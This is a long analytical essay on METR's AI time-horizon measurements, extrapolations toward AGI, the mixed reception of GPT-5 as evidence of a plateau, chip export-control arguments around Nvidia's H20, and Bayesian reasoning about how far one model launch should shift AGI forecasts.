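Exam scores stop being informative once they reach 100%, and a 10-point rise on one exam can't be compared with a 10-point rise on another. METR tried to avoid both problems by measuring tasks by how long they take people. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It doesn't measure how long the model works, which is usually much less.

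For the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks:

- 66 single steps that take a software developer between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out the right file from a list
- 97 tasks in software, machine learning and computer security that take between a minute and 30 hours
- 7 research engineering problems of eight hours each

The researchers collected more than 800 timed attempts by people, totalling 2,529 hours. Most of them had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and they averaged about five years of relevant experience. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully. The researchers had to estimate this length for 21 tasks. Each model then tried each task about eight times.

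The last step fits a curve to the results. For a task that takes people time *t* and a model with horizon *h*, the model's chance of success is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half for any β. The paper estimated o3's horizon at 110 minutes and found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. If the 80% horizon is five times shorter, β is about 0.86. On this curve, o3 would complete 80% of 22-minute tasks, 36% of tasks lasting three hours and 40 minutes, and 12% of those lasting 18 hours. A model with a two-hour horizon is therefore far from able to take over two-hour jobs.

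The best models' time horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. GPT-2's horizon in 2019 was two seconds. Growth seemed to have sped up in 2024, but the evidence for that came from few models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) repeated the measurements with 228 tasks. The horizons below are in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals for the new estimates.

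| Model | Release | Original tasks | Expanded tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 | 4 (2–7) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 (170–729) |

The doubling time since 2019 was still about 196 days, but it was 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. METR acknowledged that part of the change came from the choice of tasks. On the figures available at the time, GPT-5's horizon of two hours and 17 minutes was slightly above the trend.

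The growth rate is more reliable than any single model's time horizon. If the tasks happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the ratio between one model's horizon and the next changes little. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this by allowing for errors in the human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, while counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people.

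Two models with the same 50% horizon can differ in how reliably they complete short tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique that reanalyses METR's data, treats the whole fitted curve of success against task length as a more complete summary than the 50% horizon.

### Extrapolating the trend

Kwa and colleagues extended the line to tasks of one working month, or 167 hours. They chose a month partly because new employees begin to be useful after about that long. From o3's 110 minutes, 167 hours is a 91-fold increase, or 6.5 doublings. At one doubling every 207 days, that takes 1,347 days from o3's release, so it would arrive in December 2028. The date depends heavily on the doubling time:

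| Doubling time | Basis | 40-hour horizon | 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Growth since 2024, expanded tasks | May 2026 | November 2026 |
| 131 days | Growth since 2023, expanded tasks | November 2026 | August 2027 |
| 207 days | Growth since 2019, original paper | October 2027 | December 2028 |
| 365 days | Illustrative slowdown | September 2029 | October 2031 |

The paper's central estimate was mid-2029, somewhat later than the third row, because o3 was already above the long-run trend. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) put that year's doubling time at about 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024. Greenblatt had thought a much larger jump, to around eight hours, was possible by then, so a person could see the growth as faster than the historical trend and still be disappointed by it.

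*METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post, attributed the recent speed of progress to rapid growth in spending on reinforcement learning. That spending could multiply quickly because it started from a small base, but once it made up a large part of each company's computing budget, it could grow only as fast as the budget. The post therefore predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, but still gave a median estimate of three years to AGI.

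The slowdown hadn't appeared by late 2026. In February, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), a METR researcher, explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the test had too few long tasks to tell strong models apart. METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more. In May, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

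In November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. Reaching a one-week horizon by November matches the 131-day row of the table and is almost a year ahead of the 207-day row. The comparison is rough because METR changed the tasks, but the 2025 extrapolation was conservative. At the new rate, a one-month horizon would arrive around the middle of 2027.

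### Software work outside the tests

Some of the best contrary evidence in 2025 also came from METR. In a trial published that July, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects that they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Most used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected it to make them 24% faster, and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster.

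The trial was small and tested a particular group with tools from early 2025. It doesn't contradict the time horizon, because the two studies compared AI with different people. METR timed its test tasks on contractors who were new to the code. When Kwa and colleagues tried some of METR's own programming jobs, contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. By that ratio, a two-hour horizon equals seven to 24 minutes of a maintainer's time, and a developer can easily spend that long explaining the job to an AI and correcting its work.

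METR also checked whether working code was usable by giving 18 tasks from the same kind of projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model's code passed the projects' automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to use, because of missing tests, poor documentation or untidy code. This is a serious problem for scores based only on automatic tests, and it persisted with later models. In March 2026 METR reported that maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench, a widely used programming test, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026).

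The slowdown that METR measured among developers doesn't seem to have lasted. When METR repeated the trial with newer tools, the estimates shifted towards a speed-up, but many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which made the result hard to trust. METR then tried a design in which everyone works on the same task with a randomly assigned model. In the pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people spent eight hours trying to make a training script run faster. Those using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot measured the gain from one model to the next. A short optimisation task with a clear score is also the kind of work that suits AI best.

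Models still lag on open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its November update, and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. Yet METR rated newer models as borderline above its standard on such tasks, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Epoch AI also tested six models on tasks from its own work, and Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) found that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

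The widest gap is between time horizons projected from test scores and the AI companies' own data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared these projections with internal figures from OpenAI and Google, both at 80% success. For the same models, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. One projection for the best models in September 2026 was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which works out to about 12 minutes.

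This is strong evidence against using a time horizon to measure what AI can do in an office, but the size of the gap depends partly on the 80% threshold. If a quarter of employees' requests are impossible or leave out necessary information, no model can reach 80% at any length. Naam's figures for OpenAI also showed much slower growth from June to October than the projections did. The slower growth challenges short timelines more than the gap does, because a fixed gap would only delay the trend. However, four months is a short period for judging a growth rate.

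### From test scores to powerful AI by 2027

The most prominent supporters of export controls who argued from these results worked at Anthropic. Jack Clark, a co-founder who leads its policy work, wrote at the end of August 2025 that progress was on track for a company to be able to build "powerful AI" by the end of 2026 and run many copies of it in 2027. He used Amodei's definition, which compares such AI to Nobel Prize winners, and said there were many reasons it might not happen. He noted that people had tested language models on three-digit multiplication five years earlier and were now testing them on condensed matter physics. Clark gave Congress the same forecast when he testified in favour of tighter controls.

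*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, shows more clearly how a test result could lead to a view on chips. *AI 2027* noted that horizons had doubled about every four months since 2024. If the doubling continued to speed up, AI could by early 2027 complete software tasks that take people years. In the scenario, an American company uses such AI to speed up its own research, and each generation helps to build the next. Chinese companies have good researchers but only about 12% of the world's AI computing, so they fall behind and steal an American model. A reader who accepts this scenario has an obvious reason to want China's share of computing kept small, although Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote it as a forecast, not as a case for export controls, and later revised their dates.

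The 2025 test results supported the first part of this argument, that AI was rapidly improving at software tasks with checkable answers. They gave much less support to the next part, that such AI would greatly speed up AI research, because research also involves choosing what to work on and judging unclear results. The developer trial also gave direct reason not to assume that high scores meant faster work.

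METR produced better evidence on research in November 2026, when it assessed Anthropic from the inside. It concluded that capabilities there had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI itself probably accounted for most of the speedup. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, described this as several months ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule. Outsiders can't fully check the finding, because Anthropic had METR remove some of the most important evidence from the published version. Even so, it makes the restriction camp's reasoning considerably stronger than when Clark wrote, although models still fell short of his definition on work that needs judgement.

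Companies achieved these test scores by using more computing power for reinforcement learning and for each answer. That is a better argument that a rival lacks chips than the scores alone, which don't show what a rival lacks. If progress slows when the use of computing power can no longer grow so quickly, as *METR Time Horizons* expected, the slowdown would make AGI less imminent but also confirm that progress depends on chips.

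### Why reasoning models made the H20 more valuable

Reasoning models also changed which chips mattered. They made more use of the H20's main strength, its memory:

| | H100 | H20 | H20 relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | 1,979 trillion | 296 trillion | 15% |
| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB | 120% |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB per second | 4.0 TB per second | 119% |

Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can read its memory. Training processes many tokens at once, which takes a lot of processing power, so the H20 does badly at it. In inference, a model writes one token at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters again for each one. If a model's 40 billion parameters take up 40 GB, an H20 can read them at most 100 times a second and an H100 84 times, so those are also the most tokens per second each chip can write for a single user. The calculations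 for each token take far less time than the reading, so most of the H100's extra processing power sits idle.

A company can use that idle processing power by serving several users with each reading of the parameters. In this example, the H20 runs out of processing power at about 37 users and the H100 at about 295, so the H100 does much better with many short conversations. Long reasoning removes part of that advantage because the chip must also store and read a record of each user's text so far, which grows with every token and can't be shared between users. Fewer users then fit on a chip, and memory again becomes the limit. The H20 therefore works best when a model writes long answers. It can also help train reasoning models, since reinforcement learning requires the model to write many attempts at every problem.

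Supporters of export restrictions argued that processing power was the wrong basis for the limits. In July 2025, after the government decided to allow H20 sales again, about 20 former officials and policy experts, including Pottinger, asked the Commerce Secretary to reverse the decision. They wrote that the H20 was not outdated, because it outperformed the H100 at inference, which was driving the latest gains in AI.

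Nvidia drew the opposite conclusion from the same engineering. Huang told the company's developer conference in March 2025 that reasoning models and AI agents would need about 100 times as much computing as the industry had expected a year before. In May he said that China's AI market could soon be worth $50 billion and that American companies should not give it up. If he was right about demand, each H20 sold to China was worth more to Nvidia and did more for Chinese AI. The H20's strength at inference made the decision about a ban more important, but a ban's effect also depended on how quickly Chinese buyers could get comparable chips elsewhere.

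## The reception of GPT-5 as evidence of a plateau

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, less than a month after AI systems achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Within days, many commentators were asking whether AI had stopped improving. The name had raised expectations because GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each been an obvious leap over the previous model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had raised them further by calling GPT-5 a significant step towards AGI and comparing it to a PhD-level expert in any subject.

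### What OpenAI released

GPT-5 was several models under one name. In ChatGPT, a program called a router looked at each request and sent it either to a fast model or to a slower reasoning model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes most of them as successors to models that people already had:

| Older model | GPT-5 version | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Main | Quick answers to most questions |
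| o3 | Thinking | Harder problems |
| o3 Pro | Thinking Pro | The hardest problems, with extra computing for each answer |
| GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini | Mini versions of Main and Thinking | Requests from users who have reached their limit |

Before GPT-5, only a small percentage of paying users used a reasoning model on any given day, Altman said, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. GPT-5's router automatically gave such models to all of ChatGPT's roughly 700 million weekly users, including those who paid nothing, and CSET expected most of them to notice a large improvement.

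The launch of GPT-5 went badly. The router stopped working for part of the first day, which Altman said made the model seem "way dumber". OpenAI had also removed the older models from ChatGPT without warning. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Plus Users Can Keep Using GPT-4o After Complaints About GPT-5* (2025) described complaints about short replies, tight usage limits and the loss of GPT-4o's personality. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, added that OpenAI had presented misleading performance charts.

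OpenAI let subscribers return to GPT-4o the next day and promised to double their usage limits. By 13 August they could also choose between the fast and reasoning models themselves and send the reasoning model up to 3,000 messages a week, as BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* (2025) reported.

Most of these complaints are weak evidence about the pace of AI progress. Users who missed GPT-4o's warmth, for example, were not judging whether GPT-5 was better at mathematics. The broken router did make answers worse. The problem was brief, but it came on the day when many people formed their opinion of the model.

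### The scores

The test results were better than the reception, though they did not show a leap:

| Test | GPT-5's result at launch |
|---|---|
| LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers | First in every category |
| Artificial Analysis's index, which combines several tests | First |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | Best score so far |
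| GPQA (PhD-level science) | About level with Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok |
| ARC-AGI-2 (unfamiliar puzzles) | Well behind Grok 4 |
| METR's time horizon | 2 hours 17 minutes, a record |

CSET noted that GPT-5 led its competitors by only a few percentage points on most tests and improved only modestly on o3. Transformer reported that it did about as well as o3 on several coding tests. The forecaster Peter Wildeford wrote in *GPT-5: a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people* that GPT-5's gain in advanced mathematics was in line with the existing trend. Sayash Kapoor's team at Princeton tested leading models on scientific research, web tasks, coding and customer service, and found that GPT-5 was consistently in the middle of the group but cheaper and much faster than the others.

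The gain over o3 looked small partly because o3 had come out less than four months earlier. The difference between the two models' time horizons implies a doubling every 204 days on METR's original tasks, almost exactly the average since 2019, and every 137 days on its later, expanded set. Two models are too few to make either figure reliable, but neither looks like a plateau. But if time horizons had kept doubling every four months, as they had recently, GPT-5's would have been about three hours, so people who expected that pace had some reason to be disappointed.

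### The case for a plateau

Gary Marcus, who had argued since 2022 that larger language models would not lead to AGI, made the fullest case that GPT-5 was evidence of a plateau. He published *GPT-5: Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming* (2025) two days after the launch and a New York Times essay, *The Fever Dream of Imminent ‘Superintelligence’ Is Finally Breaking* (2025), on 3 September.

Marcus argued against scaling, the idea that training models on more data with more computing power will eventually produce AGI. He pointed out that this was a hypothesis based on past trends, not a law of nature, and argued that the trends had weakened. Grok 4 had received 100 times as much training as Grok 2 but was only moderately better, and Meta's very large Llama 4 had also disappointed. GPT-5 still broke the rules of chess, made up facts and failed some simple questions. Marcus attributed such mistakes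 to language models generalising poorly to problems unlike their training data, which he thought more training of the same kind wouldn't fix. He concluded that the chance of AGI by 2027 now seemed remote.

Marcus's position was more moderate than the headlines suggested. He called GPT-5 "not a terrible model", accepted that AI was making real progress in some respects, and wrote in *OpenAI’s Waterloo?* that AGI might come in the next decade. He recommended regulation of AI companies and public support for other kinds of research, and did not argue for selling more chips abroad.

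The Financial Times article *Is AI hitting a wall?* (Heikkilä, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2025) connected the disappointment to chip policy. It quoted Marcus and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Russell compared the moment to the 1980s, when investors abandoned an earlier generation of AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, saw diminishing returns in models trained only on text, but no ceiling for systems that learn from video. Kapoor noted that AI companies were placing engineers inside their clients' businesses, and thought the companies wouldn't bother if they were close to automating all human work. That is fair evidence against AGI within months, but weaker evidence against AGI within five years, because a company that expected it by then would still want revenue in the meantime.

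The article also quoted Altman as saying that AI models were still improving rapidly but that chatbots were "not going to get much better". Both statements can be true because many everyday questions have a straightforward answer that existing models already give. A more capable model can't improve much on those answers, but it may still be far better at writing software.

On 9 August David Sacks, Trump's chief adviser on AI, posted a different argument on X, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reprinted with an endorsement from the economist Tyler Cowen. Sacks reasoned that in a rapid takeoff the leading model would improve itself and leave the others behind. Instead, he wrote, the top models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were becoming specialised. He called this a "Goldilocks" situation, with five major American companies competing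 vigorously and people still directing what AI did. He described AGI as overhyped, but he also praised the strong improvement in AI models and warned that the situation could change. He did not mention GPT-5 by name.

Sriram Krishnan, his colleague at the White House, wrote on X that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

### Slower progress, a close race and distant AGI

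These statements mix three claims: that progress has slowed, that no company is pulling away, and that AGI is not near. Marcus argued for all three. Sacks argued mainly that no company was pulling away, while Krishnan's remark was only about AGI.

GPT-5 was good evidence of a close race. OpenAI once had a clear lead, but its most anticipated model was only slightly ahead on most tests and behind on some. Companies keep some of their best work private (OpenAI had not released the system that earned its Olympiad medal), but Sacks and Marcus were right that the race was close among public models.

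A close race is weak evidence against a future takeoff, though. People who expect one generally think it will start when AI can do most of the work of AI research. Before then, companies that hire from the same pool of researchers and learn from each other's methods should stay close, whether or not a takeoff is coming. *AI 2027* forecast that AI would not reach that point until 2027. The similar scores of August 2025 therefore showed that a takeoff hadn't begun, which few people disputed. But they weakened the case for chip controls for anyone who had thought that a lead of a few months would already grow by itself.

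GPT-5 was least informative about AGI. A spectacular model would have made AGI within a year or two more likely, so an ordinary one made it somewhat less likely. But Krishnan said that events had proved the idea of imminent AGI wrong, and one model from one company could not prove that unless "imminent" meant within months. Marcus himself wrote on X that he might accept an estimate of 8 to 15 years, which is soon enough to matter to a government deciding where to allow data centres and chip factories.

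### GPT-5 compared with GPT-4

Whether progress had slowed depends on what one compares GPT-5 with. Reviewers mostly compared it with rival models a few months old. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, an essay by the journalist Garrison Lovely, argued that the fair comparison was with GPT-4, just as people had compared GPT-4 with GPT-3. Epoch AI made the same comparison using METR's time horizons:

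| | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time between releases | 34 months | 29 months |
| Growth in time horizon | 36-fold | 25-fold |
| Doubling time this implies | 6.6 months | 6.2 months |

Obsolete conceded that its own, similar figures suggested a relative slowdown, but it did not need to. GPT-5's time horizon grew by a smaller multiple over a period five months shorter, and its monthly growth was slightly faster.

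New Scientist had reported that GPT-5's gains on many tests were smaller than GPT-4's. When Obsolete asked for examples, the reporter named MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. On MMLU, GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 scored 86%. Only 14 points remained to be gained, so no later model could have repeated the 42-point gain. Larger gains were still possible on harder tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 65%. GPT-5 also cost about a tenth as much as GPT-4 for the same amount of text.

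Choosing harder tests can bias the result in the other direction. Epoch AI also compared scores on tests that were prominent at the time and difficult for the older model, which are likely to show large gains. It acknowledged that its choice of tests was subjective. The time horizon is less open to this objection because METR tests old and new models on the same set of tasks.

GPT-5 felt like a small step despite the large overall gain since GPT-4 because users had already had most of the improvement. OpenAI had released little of importance between GPT-3 and GPT-4 except GPT-3.5, but between GPT-4 and GPT-5 it released GPT-4o, o1 and o3, and its rivals also released strong models. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* suggested that OpenAI could have avoided the confusion by releasing o3 as GPT-5. AI would have been just as capable in August, but it would have been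 much harder to argue that progress had plateaued.

The computer scientist Cal Newport made a better objection in his New Yorker article about GPT-5, *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* He compared a model's initial training to building a car and its later training to tuning the engine, and argued that the reasoning models had brought higher test scores without the large practical gains of earlier generations. METR's trial with software developers, published a month before, gave this some support. But his objection is to the tests and applies to o3 as much as to GPT-5, so the August launch added little to it.

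### OpenAI's decision not to train a larger model

Marcus wrote that GPT-5 showed "decisively that scaling has lost steam". But GPT-5 could not show what scaling up would do, because OpenAI had not scaled it up much. Rohan Pandey, who worked on GPT-5, said that the computing used for initial training had grown about 100-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but not for GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimated that OpenAI had probably used less computing for the final training of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released that February.

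Marcus's answer to this is the sceptics' strongest point. On X he maintained that GPT-5 was surely larger than the original GPT-4, and that if it wasn't, that was even more reason to think OpenAI knew scaling had reached diminishing returns. OpenAI had raised tens of billions of dollars, had the best information about its own experiments, and still chose not to train a much larger model. It had also tried scaling with GPT-4.5, which many people found disappointing. Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

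OpenAI's choice shows that it had better uses for its computing power. Epoch AI illustrated one of them with rough figures for a company that spends $200 million on a model's initial training and $2 million on the later stages. With the new reasoning methods, the same $2 million could give equal performance after only $20 million of initial training. A company that discovers this will take the cheaper route even if the expensive one still works. OpenAI's choice is therefore evidence that larger models had become a relatively poor investment in 2025, but weaker evidence that making models larger had stopped improving them.

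A shortage of chips is the other likely reason. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025, and that continuing the 100-fold pattern would have tied up around half of them for three months. OpenAI needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments. Altman similarly said that the company could have made another giant model but could not have supplied everyone who wanted to use it. After the launch, according to The Stack, he warned of "capacity tradeoffs" and set out which customers would get computing power first.

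Even on this account, the old pattern of scaling would be hard to sustain. To train a model 100 times larger every two years, a company must increase its computing capacity tenfold each year, which You called unrealistic. He didn't expect a training run as large as the pattern implied for GPT-5 until 2027. Epoch AI also thought that spending on reasoning methods could keep growing at its current rate for little more than a year. Anyone whose short timeline relied on either kind of growth continuing had a reason to lengthen it.

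Progress had not yet slowed, even though model size was growing more slowly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its combined index had grown almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before. The speedup began at roughly the time reasoning models appeared.

The chip shortage also complicates the use of GPT-5 in arguments for exporting chips. The export camp could reasonably cite the model as a sign that AGI was further off. But if OpenAI held back because even it had too few chips, then chips were still limiting progress at the frontier, as the restriction camp believed.

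### How far the plateau reading spread in Washington

The best-known evidence that GPT-5 changed minds in Washington is a single post on X. Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate, wrote that the question of what would happen "now that GPT-5 is a failure" had already spread through the city's policy world. He said "tons of people" who barely used AI had asked him about it in the previous week, though he didn't consider GPT-5 a failure.

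Kasten gave no names, numbers or government offices. People who ask an acquaintance about a news story may not believe it, let alone change a policy because of it. Obsolete and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz both quoted the post, but neither added a second observation. Transformer predicted that policymakers would "no doubt" pick up the idea of a slowdown, but did not report that any had.

Press accounts were only slightly stronger. Heikkilä and colleagues reported that unnamed analysts thought Washington no longer considered AGI a risk and now wanted American chips and models to dominate the world. The only person they quoted in support, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, said the administration's efforts to spread American AI abroad were "likely" due to a different belief about a sudden takeoff. McBride was outside the government and was making an informed guess about officials' motives.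 The article also initially omitted half of a comment by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, in which he warned that AI was still advancing very rapidly. The newspaper restored it after he complained.

Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, documented a wider change of tone. Altman now called AGI "not a super-useful term". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted in April that AGI would arrive within three to five years, but now urged the industry to stop fixating on superhuman AI. Most of the people Goldman quoted, however, were executives and investors, who had commercial reasons to lower expectations after a poorly received launch. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, suspected that Altman wanted to avoid regulation.

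The statements by Sacks and Krishnan are better evidence because both men worked on AI policy in the White House. They show that two influential officials found the plateau story useful or convincing, but not that it changed their position. In July, before GPT-5 came out, the administration had already decided to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again. Mowshowitz also argued that Sacks had been saying much the same thing since he joined the government. The change of tone didn't last. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that in 2026 the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give more companies access to its Mythos model because of the model's ability to develop cyberattacks.

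### The comparison with R1

Mowshowitz set out his own explanation for the reaction in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*. He argued that the circumstances that had led people to overrate R1 in January now led them to underrate GPT-5:

| | R1, January 2025 | GPT-5, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | The $6 million figure made it seem far cheaper than it was | People assumed OpenAI had used far more computing than it had |
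| First experience | A clean app that displayed the model's reasoning | A broken router, tight limits and missing models |
| What people judged | A fresh style that made the model seem better than it was | Often the fast model, when the reasoning model was the real advance |
| Timing | A gap between other companies' releases | Just after a release from Anthropic, with o3 already familiar |
| Story | China had momentum | OpenAI had lost it |

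Most of the comparison holds up. The false beliefs about cost are particularly close parallels, since in both cases people judged a model against an amount of computing that its developer hadn't used. His reason for dismissing the Princeton results is weaker. He argued that Kapoor's team must have been describing the version that used the router, but OpenAI gave developers direct access to the reasoning model, so the researchers may well have tested that.

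The stock market didn't react to GPT-5 as it had to R1, as Mowshowitz acknowledged. Nvidia had lost 17% of its value in a day after R1, but in mid-August its shares were close to a record high. Investors evidently didn't think that a disappointing GPT-5 meant less demand for chips. Altman also told journalists that business demand for OpenAI's models had doubled since the release.

People had overrated a Chinese model and then underrated an American one, and both errors made America's lead over China look smaller than it was. Mowshowitz worried about what would happen if DeepSeek then released a fairly good model while Washington still thought of GPT-5 as a failure.

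He concluded that America was well ahead and improving rapidly, that AGI was probably still coming, and that export controls remained vital. The comparison with R1 doesn't establish any of these claims. If the reception of GPT-5 was badly distorted, people should disregard it and return to what they believed in July, when the two camps already disagreed about chips.

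## How far one model launch should move an AGI forecast

GPT-5 was a modest improvement on o3. Even people who set aside the broken router had to decide how much a modest improvement should change their estimate of when AGI would arrive. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief after new evidence, helps with this. People have to supply the probabilities themselves, but they can use the rule to work out what they must have believed beforehand for a given change of mind to make sense.

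### Bayes' rule in odds form

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A 30% probability of AGI by 2030 leaves a 70% probability of no AGI by then, so the odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. In odds form, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and changes nothing, however surprising it is. The probability of a hypothesis is its odds divided by one plus its odds.

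In an invented example, a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 30% chance, and a leading company then releases a flagship model that is only modestly better than the last one. The forecaster thinks such a release had a probability of 0.5 if AGI is coming by 2030 and 0.7 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.7, or 0.71. The odds of AGI by 2030 therefore fall from 0.43 to 0.31, and the probability falls from 30% to 23%.

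The size of the fall depends on how unlikely the forecaster thought an incremental model would be on the way to AGI:

| Chance of an incremental model if AGI comes by 2030 | Chance if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | New probability of AGI by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.71 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 6% |
| 0.0165 | 0.7 | 0.024 | 1% |

The last row tests Sriram Krishnan's remark that events had "effectively proven wrong" the notion of imminent AGI. He gave no numbers, but a claim that strong suggests a probability of 1% or less. Moving from 30% to 1% takes a likelihood ratio of about 42 to 1 against. The forecaster would have to believe that, in a world heading for AGI by 2030, only about one flagship model in 60 would be incremental. That is very hard to defend, because companies release models every few months and even rapid progress would include many ordinary launches.

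Someone who started at 5% needs a likelihood ratio of only about 5 to 1 to fall to 1%. Krishnan may have started there, but if so, he had mostly ruled out imminent AGI before GPT-5 appeared. Tyler Cowen was more careful in Marginal Revolution. He was pleased with GPT-5 but thought it counted against the more extreme scenarios for AI. Bayes' rule supports the direction of that change, and he didn't claim it was large.

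### Whether R1 proved that China would soon lead

The same method works for R1. Mowshowitz recalled that people panicked in January 2025 about China having "caught up". With more than two hypotheses, one multiplies each starting probability by the probability of the evidence, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. These numbers are also invented:

| Hypothesis | Before R1 | Chance of a model like R1 | After R1 |
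|---|---|---|---|
| China will take the lead within two years | 10% | 0.8 | 18% |
| China will stay a few months behind | 40% | 0.8 | 71% |
| China is years behind | 50% | 0.1 | 11% |

R1 nearly doubles the chance of a Chinese lead, but only because it makes a gap of several years much less likely. It gives no reason to think that China will overtake the US rather than stay close behind, since a model like R1 was equally likely in both cases. One could argue that such quick imitation showed momentum and lower the middle figure to, say, 0.6, but R1 would still be far from proof of a coming Chinese lead. To raise the chance of a Chinese lead from 10% to 90%, R1 would have to be 81 times as likely if China was about to lead as if it wasn't. OpenAI had previewed o1 four months earlier, and Mowshowitz called R1 "a pure fast follow", which is what one would expect from a country in close second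 place.

### What makes the justified change smaller

How far a launch should move a forecast depends on what the forecaster had predicted. In the podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) called it impressive that AI time horizons were doubling every four months, but he did not shorten his timeline, since he had expected that pace. Similarly, anyone who had already taken account of o3 in April 2025 should have counted only what GPT-5 added to o3. The argument that GPT-5 was a huge advance on GPT-4 is a fair reply to someone who says that progress has stopped, but a forecaster who shortened a timeline after o1 and o3, and again because of GPT-5's whole gain over GPT-4, would count the same progress twice.

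A score that fits an existing trend carries little information because people on both sides expected something close to it. METR's original time horizon for GPT-5 matched the long-run trend and fell well short of what doubling every four months would have given, but the measurement was too imprecise to support the slower trend strongly. The confidence interval on METR's later estimate ran from about two to eight hours. If the original estimate had the same relative error, and that error followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the original score favours the slower trend by only 1.3 to 1. On METR's expanded tasks, the same calculation favours the faster trend by 1.1 to 1. Even a forecaster who treated the faster trend as equivalent to AGI by 2030 would move its probability from 30% to 25% on the original tasks, or to 33% on the expanded ones.

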